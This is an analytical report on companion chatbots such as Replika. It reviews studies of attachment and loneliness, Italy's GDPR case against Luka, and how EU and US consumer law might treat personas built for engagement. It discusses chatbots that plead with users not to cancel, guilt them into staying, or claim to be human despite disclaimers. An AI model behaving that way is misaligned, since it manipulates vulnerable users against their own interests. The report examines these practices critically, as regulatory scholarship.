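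Users' attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found the typical 2025 release a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that peak. An operator that tested personas on new users would probably choose a moderately warm one, and would overestimate how much people would still enjoy it a month later.

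After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The margins of error rule out average differences of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these people missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, because after a month they were in about the same state as a group in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

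The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version, from March 2025, was more positive, and 404 Media quotes it as finding that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

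In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues report that daily conversations in the same trial moved participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. They also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Both groups' preferences moved towards the kind of partner they had just talked to, human or AI.

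### Why surveys of users cannot settle the question

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes on loneliness, dependence and the other measures. Heavier use may not have caused these outcomes, although news reports often present the finding as evidence of harm. The researchers did not control how much each person chatted beyond the daily minimum, and people who were already struggling may have chatted more.

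A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of lonely people but only 10% of the others use a companion chatbot. The town then has 160 users, 80 of them lonely, and 840 non-users, 120 of them lonely. Half of the users are lonely, compared with one in seven non-users, even though the chatbot has not changed how anybody feels.

Surveys of users also contradict each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections.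 *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that linked companion use to higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. The populations and products differ, and people in each place may start using chatbots for different reasons.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who had increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, this effect disappeared, but people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more. The evidence that loneliness leads people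 to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, because other changes in someone's life could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a commercial product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. Those who were still using them heavily spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The indirect association between chatbot use and wellbeing through this chain was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. The study also measured later chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same second survey, so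 it would have found the same result if people had become unhappy, withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

### When the operator changes the companion

Stronger evidence of harm comes from a change that users did not choose. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide. The feature was part of its paid subscription, and roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who compared the change to being in love with someone who then "got a damn lobotomy". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

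De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts in Replika communities before and after the update and found more mourning and signs of worse mental health afterwards. They also surveyed Replika users on Reddit, who reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology the researchers asked about. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a later version of the research, which covers 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people. This version also examines the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, after which users also wrote more about loss and about wanting the old version back.

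This research avoids the main weakness of the surveys because the change affected everyone at once, on a date the company chose, so users' loneliness cannot have caused it. However, the posts do not show how many customers suffered or for how long, since upset people are more likely to post and a forum full of grief may encourage more of it. Posts expressing grief are also not enough to diagnose a mental disorder.

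The users' accounts suggest that they mourned a particular character. The app still worked and kept their companion's name and chat history. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people felt they had lost the original companion, much as relatives may feel when an illness alters someone's personality. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which looks at companions lost during a change of regulation in China, also concludes from earlier research that users may see a different companion even if the service keeps running and its data stays intact. In March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

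Regulators as well as operators can cause this kind of distress, since Replika acted under regulatory pressure and over a real concern about children. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* also cites a preprint by Do and colleagues, who found that anxiety, grief and suicide-related language rose immediately after disruptions to companions. Several of these reactions were worse where users lacked support during the transition. An order to remove a feature could therefore require notice and a gradual change, unless the feature is dangerous enough to stop at once.

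### Minors and people in crisis

The trials described above recruited adults or university students, so their average results are weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. The teenagers' accounts of overreliance in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* show that some find it very hard to stop, but not how common this is. The case for stricter rules for minors therefore relies on such accounts and on caution. The unfairness test also supports stricter rules, because a child is less able than an adult to recognise a sales technique when it comes from an apparent friend, and so to avoid the injury.

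Trials are also bad at detecting rare, severe harm. Suppose a companion chatbot led one user in 10,000 to serious self-harm. A trial the size of Kirk's would most likely contain no such case, and its researchers monitored participants' welfare throughout, as ethics rules require. Among Character.AI's 12 million monthly users, the same rate would mean 1,200 people. A trial can therefore find no average effect on mental health even if a chatbot gravely harms a few users. Several lawsuits allege that companion chatbots contributed to users' deaths.

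The evidence on how companion chatbots affect people in crisis is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts, but such reports do not show what would have happened without the app. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research on social media posts that found both effects. A chatbot could plausibly help one person and make another worse, depending on how it replies when someone mentions suicide. Regulators can justify rules about that reply without deciding whether companion chatbots are good or bad for people in general.

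### Which injuries are well shown?

The best-supported injury is the distress users feel when an operator abruptly changes or withdraws a companion. The cause is clear, many users described the distress at the time, and they could hardly have avoided it once they were attached, although nobody knows how many suffered lasting harm. There is also good experimental evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour by a chatbot increases users' attachment and their wish for more AI companionship without improving their wellbeing over a month. It is debatable whether this is an injury, but the case is stronger when users pay every month for conversations they enjoy less and less, because they lose money as well as time.

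Companion chatbots plausibly displace human contact and leave some heavy users lonelier. The deactivation trial and the year-long surveys suggest this, but the trial studied general assistants and the surveys cannot exclude other causes. Serious harm to vulnerable people is also plausible, and its gravity can justify precautions before anyone has measured how often it happens. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly treats dependence and displacement as documented in some groups but not yet measured across the whole population.

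The evidence does not support the claim that companion chatbots make the average adult user lonelier or mentally ill, or the marketing of them as a lasting remedy for loneliness. They give ordinary adults a small but real comfort that seems to fade within a day. A regulator weighing injury against benefit for these users would have little reason to ban the product and equally little reason to excuse tactics that make it hard to leave.

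## What did Italy do about Replika, and what has the EU added?

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered Luka, the San Francisco company that operates Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order closed the app to Italian users. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and fined Luka €5 million under the same law in 2025. The legal issues were therefore privacy notices and age checks, although the concern behind the case was what a simulated friend might do to children and fragile adults.

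### The emergency order of February 2023

The Garante's emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), starts from press reports about tests of Replika. According to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023), the Garante cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people.

According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which is the fullest account of the case, Luka asked new users in February 2023 only for a name, an email address and a gender. It had no means of blocking users who made clear in conversation that they were under age, so children risked receiving sexually explicit replies. Luka countered that its mobile app already had an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth and turns minors away, and that it kept adult content behind a paywall. The Garante nevertheless concluded that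 Replika had no age check, either at registration or during use.

The emergency order also cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects sensitive data such as details of a person's health or sex life. People tell companion chatbots many such details. Luka argued that users give explicit consent by sharing them spontaneously. The Garante never ruled on this argument because it left Article 9 out of the charges it brought a year later.

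Luka blocked Replika in Italy, in the app and on its website. That month it also removed erotic roleplay worldwide, which distressed many users. The Italian order did not require that removal. It limited data processing only in Italy, so Luka could still decide what the product should be elsewhere.

### Six conditions and Luka's answers

Luka asked the Garante twice in the spring of 2023 to lift the order, and the two sides met at a hearing on May 31. On June 22, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

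1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered and before they used the service;
2. put an age gate on every registration page;
3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a minor whom the gate had turned away could not simply enter another date of birth;
4. give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data and to object to its use;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that analyses users' language and blocks likely minors;
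6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

Only the sixth condition concerns what the chatbot writes, and it relies on users to object. Someone attached to a persona is unlikely to flag "I would miss you" as inappropriate.

Luka had already told the Garante on June 14 how it planned to return. Italian users would get no sexual conversations, but they could choose between a free version and a paid version with romantic content. Luka presented the payment card as a further check on age, though a weak one, since a teenager may have a card or borrow a parent's. The plan also made romance the paid feature. The Garante recounts the proposal without objecting to it, and none of the six conditions restricts romantic content.

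On July 14, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions. The cooling-off period would last 24 hours, and Luka would enforce it by recognising the account and placing a cookie in the browser. If users said in conversation that they were minors, the software would send them back to the age gate.

### What the €5 million fine was for

The Garante brought formal charges on February 27, 2024. They covered the service as it stood on February 2, 2023, before Luka improved it. Luka did not answer the charges or ask for a hearing. The Garante adopted its decision on April 10, 2025, and announced the fine on May 19 in its press release *AI* (2025).

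| What Luka had failed to do | GDPR articles breached | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a legal basis for each use of personal data | 5(1)(a), 6 | Luka had corrected this in its February 2024 privacy policy |
| Give users a complete and accurate privacy notice | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | Luka had corrected some errors but not others |
| Take effective steps to keep minors out | 5(1)(c), 24, 25(1) | Luka had added checks, but minors could get round them |

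The published decision leaves out the passages on the fine. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, gives the amount and the relevant GDPR articles in its summary, *AI* (2025). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, adds that Luka could have halved the fine by paying within sixty days.

**Legal basis.** The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six grounds, including the user's consent, the performance of a contract and the company's legitimate interests. Luka's policy mentioned consent, the need to provide the service and anything else that data protection law "authorized". The Garante objected that Luka had not tied any of these grounds to a particular use of data, so nobody could check whether the ground fitted the use. The policy gave no legal basis for using data to develop the language model.

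Luka later submitted an impact assessment, an internal analysis of the risks to users, which did distinguish between running the chatbot and developing the model. The document was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had done this work before February 2023. In it, Luka also relied on legitimate interests for model development without the usual three-step analysis, in which a company identifies its interest, shows that the processing is necessary and weighs that interest against users' rights. The Garante punished Luka for failing to identify its legal grounds, but did not decide whether a contract or legitimate interests could justify what Luka did with people's conversations.

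Luka offered its privacy policy to Italians only in English. The policy told children under 13 not to use the service, as US law requires, but did not make clear that 13- to 17-year-olds were also excluded. It did not say how long Luka kept data. It asked users to consent to the transfer of their data to the United States, although Luka maintained that this was not legally a transfer because it collected the data directly from users. The policy also led users to think that software was making important decisions about them, which Luka denied.

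When the Garante checked again in 2025, Replika's privacy policy was still only in English, gave no clear retention periods and could mislead users about data transfers. Even if these faults were corrected, users would not learn from the changes how a persona is built to keep them talking.

**Age checks.** Luka said that Replika was for adults only, so any data it collected from children was more than the service needed. The Garante treated this as a breach of data minimisation, the principle that a company should process no more data than its purpose requires. Articles 24 and 25(1) also oblige companies to assess risks in advance and build in protection, and the Garante found that Luka had done neither for children. It did not accept the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks as an excuse.

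The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent. It reasoned that Luka did not offer the service to minors and so did not have to identify a legal basis for processing their data. In this framework, the breach is the missing age check. A sexually explicit reply to a 12-year-old is a reason to regard that breach as serious, as were foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

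The Garante's technicians also tested the checks that Luka had added since 2023. A child who had lied about their age could later correct the date of birth in their profile and keep using the app. Anyone the age gate had rejected could avoid the cooling-off period by opening a private browsing window and registering with a new email address, even one that did not exist. The language analysis responded only when users said outright that they were minors, and then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18. Users could flag replies, but the technicians could not tell whether flagging had any effect.

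The Garante gave Luka thirty days to correct the remaining faults and sixty days to report on what it had done. The tests of the age checks are the most useful part of the decision for other regulators, because they compare a company's account of its checks with what a determined child could do to get around them.

### The separate inquiry into training

The Garante opened a second investigation alongside the fine. It asked Luka how the company had assessed the risks of developing the model behind Replika, which types of personal data it had used, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced names with codes.

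This inquiry comes closer to the business model. Luka had told the Garante in May 2023 that it improved its model with three kinds of material from users:

- reactions to individual replies, such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless";
- ratings of how a conversation had left the user feeling: happy, neutral or sad;
- snippets of the conversation that helped Luka interpret the reactions and ratings.

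Luka said it removed names, addresses and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them. It claimed that it therefore did not use personal data for model development, but it also claimed a legitimate interest in doing so. These claims are consistent only if the legitimate interest covers removing the identifiers and the resulting data is anonymous. A snippet about an unusual illness or a troubled marriage may still identify someone without a name. If it does, the GDPR also applies to the training.

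A ruling on this point could limit how operators use intimate conversations to shape a persona. It would matter most for companies like Chai, which train on users' conversations at scale. Luka's account doesn't show that the company trained Replika to prolong conversations, since a user may "love" a reply and then close the app. But training on these ratings can still make a model more affectionate if users rate affectionate replies highly.

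### Luka's challenge and the OpenAI ruling

Luka has challenged the decision in court. In the published text of the decision, the Garante marks the challenge as pending but does not name the court or record a ruling. The fine therefore stands for now but is not final.

In the meantime the Garante has lost a similar case. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. Many of the charges were the same as those against Luka, including no legal basis for training, a poor privacy notice and no age checks. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had not been the competent authority. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

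The ruling concerns the GDPR's "one-stop shop". For processing that affects people across the EU, a company answers to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. This is called the lead authority. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, and on February 15 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante sent the Irish authority the files on continuing breaches but kept the files on breaches it regarded as having ended before February 15. It imposed the fine nine months later.

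The court held that the Garante should have handed over everything. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. The court found no legal basis for that distinction and thought it unworkable, because a judge would have to examine the breaches in detail to determine which authority had the power to examine them.

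Luka made a similar argument in May 2023. It told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where some of its staff took part in decisions about data and the language model, which would make the Dutch authority the lead regulator. The Garante rejected this because Luka had given no company name or registration document for the Dutch establishment. Luka's privacy policies also did not mention a Dutch office, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

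If Luka can prove that it had a qualifying Dutch establishment before April 10, 2025, the reasoning in the OpenAI case would probably defeat the fine. But it can't prove this on the evidence in the decision. Luka only asserted that it had a Dutch establishment, while OpenAI had a named subsidiary and formal recognition from the Irish authority.

A second passage in the ruling could help Luka more, though it is a weaker argument. The Tribunale di Roma cited two judgments of Italy's highest court in which the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy. It noted that OpenAI had neither, and as far as the decision shows, Luka has neither. A broad reading would leave the Garante unable to fine any foreign company without an Italian office. But the Tribunale also described the proceedings against OpenAI as legitimately opened, before Ireland became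 the lead authority. That would make little sense if OpenAI had needed an Italian office for the Garante to act in the first place.

Luka could also dispute that the GDPR applied to it. Because Luka is based outside the EU, the Garante had to show that the company offered its service to people there. The Garante's main evidence was Luka's statement that it had promptly blocked users in Italy. This proves that people in Italy could use Replika, but not that Luka had set out to attract them. Luka could also cite its English-only privacy policy, which counted against it on transparency, as evidence that it wasn't targeting Italians. OpenAI raised a similar objection, but the Rome court did not rule on it.

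A single judge issued the ruling, and it does not bind another court hearing Luka's case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, reports that the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal. Its subtitle's tally of Europe's response to generative AI, "one fine, zero survivors", omits the fine on Luka, which also concerns early 2023.

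Emergency powers may matter more than fines. Even when another country's authority leads a case, the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Cross-Border Data Forum says the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. The order against Replika also led it to add an age gate, long before the fine.

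### The adult whom the decision did not protect

Suppose a 40-year-old man pays €10 a month for a companion he knows is software. When he tells it he is going to cancel, it replies that it will be lonely without him. He feels guilty and keeps the subscription.

Nothing in the Garante's findings would help him, because he is old enough to use the app and a perfect privacy policy in Italian would not change the reply. The Garante punished Luka for how it handled data and for failing to keep out minors, not for simulating affection. It described Replika's roles as friend, therapist, romantic partner and mentor without finding any of them unlawful. A US complaint against Replika, by contrast, directly challenges its marketing and emotional design.

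The GDPR might protect him in a different case, where the chatbot searched its stored memories for the most painful thing to say. The law requires companies to process data fairly, and the chatbot would be using his personal data against him. An authority would have to show how the operator had used those memories. A chatbot can use a stock line such as "I'll be lonely without you" without any personal information.

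### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act, which governs AI systems whether or not they misuse personal data, has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a company may not market or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
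- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The operator in the example need not have planned to make the man feel guilty. The Act covers distortion that is only an effect of the system, and its preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them. This weakens the defence that nobody designed the chatbot to plead and that its reward model favoured pleading only because it kept people talking. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a defendant could still argue over the word "purposefully" in the Act.

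The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects a person's ability to choose. The chatbot's plea is partly open, because the man can see that it is meant to make him stay, but he cannot see the company's interest in the reply. A regulator could call that covert, while the operator could answer that every customer knows a subscription business wants to keep its subscribers.

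Harm is the larger obstacle, because the man has lost only €10 and felt guilty for an evening. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the person was, and the Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time. His case would therefore be stronger if he had made two years of payments he could not afford, or if he had become suicidal. The experiments so far have not found the average decline in mental health that would make significant harm easy to prove.

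Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm. Loneliness is not listed, and it is unclear whether an isolated but otherwise ordinary adult is in a "specific social or economic situation". The provision applies more clearly to children and people with a serious mental illness than to the man in the example.

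### The duty to disclose an AI system

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction. Providers are exempt where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty.

The man in the example gains nothing from the notice because he already knows that his companion is software. An operator might also argue that the app's name makes a notice unnecessary. Once he has the information, Article 50 does not forbid the persona from claiming to be lonely, and it does not require the operator to disclose that it chose the persona's replies to keep him subscribed.

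The article helps people who have been misled into thinking they are talking to a human, for example by a dating-site persona that passes for a member. That deception does real harm, but companion apps openly sell their chatbots as AI. Participants in the farewell experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot, and manipulative replies still kept them in the conversation.

### Consumer law may fit better

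The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which EU countries have had in their national laws since the 2000s, applies to almost any business that sells to consumers. It does not require significant harm. A practice can be unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Keeping a subscription is such a decision, because the definition includes retaining a product. The Commission's 2021 guidance also includes continuing to use an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. The directive could therefore cover pressure to stay in a chat as well as pressure to keep paying.

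A regulator could call the chatbot's reply misleading, since the operator has no grounds for claiming that the persona feels lonely. But the man may not literally believe that software gets lonely. He may give in because the sentence moves him anyway, as a reader may cry over a character in a novel.

The directive's ban on aggressive practices avoids this problem because it doesn't require the consumer to hold a false belief. It covers "undue influence", in which a trader exploits a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The operator has such power because the man cannot take his companion elsewhere. A court might still find one sad sentence too mild to limit his choice significantly. Repeated pleas, or a plea followed by a discount, would make a stronger case.

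The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair. One is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. The chatbot's plea closely resembles this, since both make the customer feel responsible for the seller's suffering. But the item mentions a job or livelihood, not loneliness, and a court cannot add to the list, so the regulator would have to prove that the plea was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

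De Freitas's farewell experiment offers limited help with that proof, because its participants had no prior relationship with the persona and were ending a conversation rather than a subscription. An operator that has tested different cancellation messages on its own customers would have much better evidence, and a consumer authority could demand it.

Courts usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, but if it foreseeably affects a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. Under the Commission's guidance, vulnerability can depend on circumstances, so lonely adults are more likely to qualify than under the AI Act's list. A company that advertises relief from loneliness would find it hard to argue that it did not foresee lonely customers.

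Consumer law therefore gives the man his best argument under the laws already in force. National consumer authorities enforce it, which in Italy means the competition authority, not the Garante.

### What the Digital Fairness Act could change

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. A review it completed in October 2024 found problems with dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text, so as of December 2026 the Act places no duties on operators.

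In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. Such a limit would continue the Garante's focus on who may use the product, and would do nothing to protect adults.

The future Act could help him by adding emotional pressure at cancellation to the blacklist. A consumer authority would then need to prove only that the chatbot had pleaded with him, not that the plea had impaired his judgement or caused significant harm. An easier cancellation process would help him less if the persona could still plead with him before he finished.

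Much depends on how the drafters define a dark pattern. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, which store users' content and share it with the public. The ban therefore doesn't cover a private conversation with Replika. If the new Act covered all online services but regulated only buttons, menus and default settings, an operator could comply by providing a clear "cancel" button and still use the persona to pressure users in the chat.

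## Is a persona built for engagement deceptive under US law?

No federal law in the United States specifically bans manipulation by AI systems. The main federal rule for operators is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC, the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Congress added these words in 1938 without defining them. Their meaning comes from decades of cases about products such as mouthwash, encyclopedias and diet pills, which the FTC summarized in two policy statements in the early 1980s. Deception concerns what a company leads people to believe, and unfairness concerns the harm it does them.

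### The test for deception

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a practice misled anyone or that the company meant it to. It considers the overall impression rather than isolated phrases, and it can act if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would form a false belief. But a company isn't liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Much of the argument over companion chatbots is about whether a user who believes the persona loves them is making the same kind of mistake.

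If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill. The agency could therefore judge an app that advertises to lonely people by its effect on an ordinary lonely person.

The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, along with claims about health, safety, cost or what a product does. It also does not judge whether people's preferences make sense, including any preference for a companion that really cares. An operator's own A/B tests could help prove that a line such as "I missed you" affects behaviour, but they would not show that it does so by making users believe something false.

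Silence can also be deceptive, but only when it leaves a false impression uncorrected, so companies don't have to disclose everything that would be useful to know. Disclaimers do not always protect them. In a case about Listerine, the FTC found that admitting the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds did not correct advertising that went on to promise fewer of them. According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI says every chat has a prominent notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. This is much better than fine print, but a persona that then insists it is human undermines the notice in the same way.

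The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, and subjective claims about matters such as taste. An opinion can still be deceptive if the person giving it does not honestly hold it. That rule is awkward to apply to a persona's declaration of love, because there may be nobody who holds the opinion.

### The test for unfairness

The FTC (1980) considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. During the 1970s the agency had used its unfairness power against practices it thought violated public policy, which worried Congress. In 1994 Congress wrote a requirement to weigh injury against benefits into the statute, according to the FTC's later history of the doctrine. The agency therefore can't call simulated love unfair just because it finds it distasteful.

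Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health. The FTC does not ordinarily count emotional harm, though it has left open doing so in extreme cases where people also suffer a tangible injury. Small losses count if enough people bear them. If a persona's pleas persuade 50,000 subscribers to pay $10 each for one more month than they wanted, their combined loss is $500,000.

When judging whether customers could have avoided a harm, the FTC starts by assuming that they can look after themselves. It intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Its examples include servicemen who took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owner bought something, and promoters who sold fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. It also cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and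 would not let a customer leave the room without signing a contract.

That case is the nearest precedent for a persona that pleads with a customer who is trying to cancel. A chatbot user can close the app, though, so the FTC would have to show that attachment makes closing it harder than it looks.

The benefits to weigh depend on which practice the agency wants to stop. A caring persona relieves loneliness for a while, so a ban on warmth would deprive users of that relief. But a chatbot's plea not to cancel gives them very little that a kind goodbye would not.

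### What FTC staff have written about dark patterns and chatbots

FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on manipulative design, in September 2022. It covers designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or steer people into giving up their privacy. Most of the examples are on-screen elements, such as a countdown timer with no real deadline or a cancel button that is hard to find. One example is "confirmshaming", which means wording a "no thanks" button to make people feel guilty for declining. A persona's pleas can make users feel guilty in a similar way.

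*The Luring Test* (2023), an FTC staff post that came closer to addressing companion chatbots, warned that people could easily come to think that a chatbot "understands them and is on their side", and that companies might exploit this unearned trust. The staff wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. They added that people should know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and whether a commercial relationship is steering a chatbot's answer towards a particular product. They discussed harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing and jobs, but not a user who stays up too late with a persona or pays for another month out of guilt.

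In *Succor Borne Every Minute* (2024), Michael Atleson, then in the FTC's advertising division, described a wave of chatbots marketed as friends, lovers, therapists and dead relatives. He told companies not to misrepresent them, and reminded them that "your AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends". In a commentary for the law firm Fenwick, Lalla, Culp and colleagues highlight another FTC concern, that companies may exploit the relationships people form with chatbots.

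It is unclear how far the FTC still endorses these posts. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency removed at least three other posts on AI published under its previous chair, Lina Khan. Press reports in March 2025 listed *The Luring Test* among the removed posts, but an archived copy dates from November 2025, so the agency may have restored it.

A removal has little legal effect because staff posts and reports do not bind the Commission or the courts, and these were based on tests that the agency still uses. The agency has also continued to bring dark-pattern cases under new leadership. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

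### Fake profiles on dating sites

The FTC has already acted against companies that used invented romantic interest to sell subscriptions. Its first case against an online dating service, in 2014, concerned JDI Dating, an English company that ran 18 websites. According to the FTC's complaint, people who set up a free profile soon received messages that seemed to come from interested members nearby. To reply, they had to pay between $10 and $30 a month. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids" and identified with only a small symbol. JDI agreed to pay $616,165.

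Staff at Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, created profiles of women who did not exist and used them to turn men with free accounts into paying members. The site called these "engager profiles". In 2016 its operator agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and several states over the fake profiles and the site's poor data security.

The FTC's 2019 case against Match Group was different because scammers, not the company, had written the messages. The FTC alleged that Match.com emailed people with free accounts saying that someone was interested in them, even when it had already flagged that person as a likely fraud. According to the complaint, Match's own analysis found that over about two years, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within a day of receiving such an email. A federal court dismissed these claims in 2022 under Section 230 of the Communications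 Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Match settled the remaining claims, including those about its cancellation process, for $14 million in 2025.

Match's defence would be harder to use for an operator whose own model generates the persona's words, though the operator might still try it if a user had written the character. The JDI case also shows that the FTC will treat a flirtatious message as a sales claim and that a small symbol will not excuse it.

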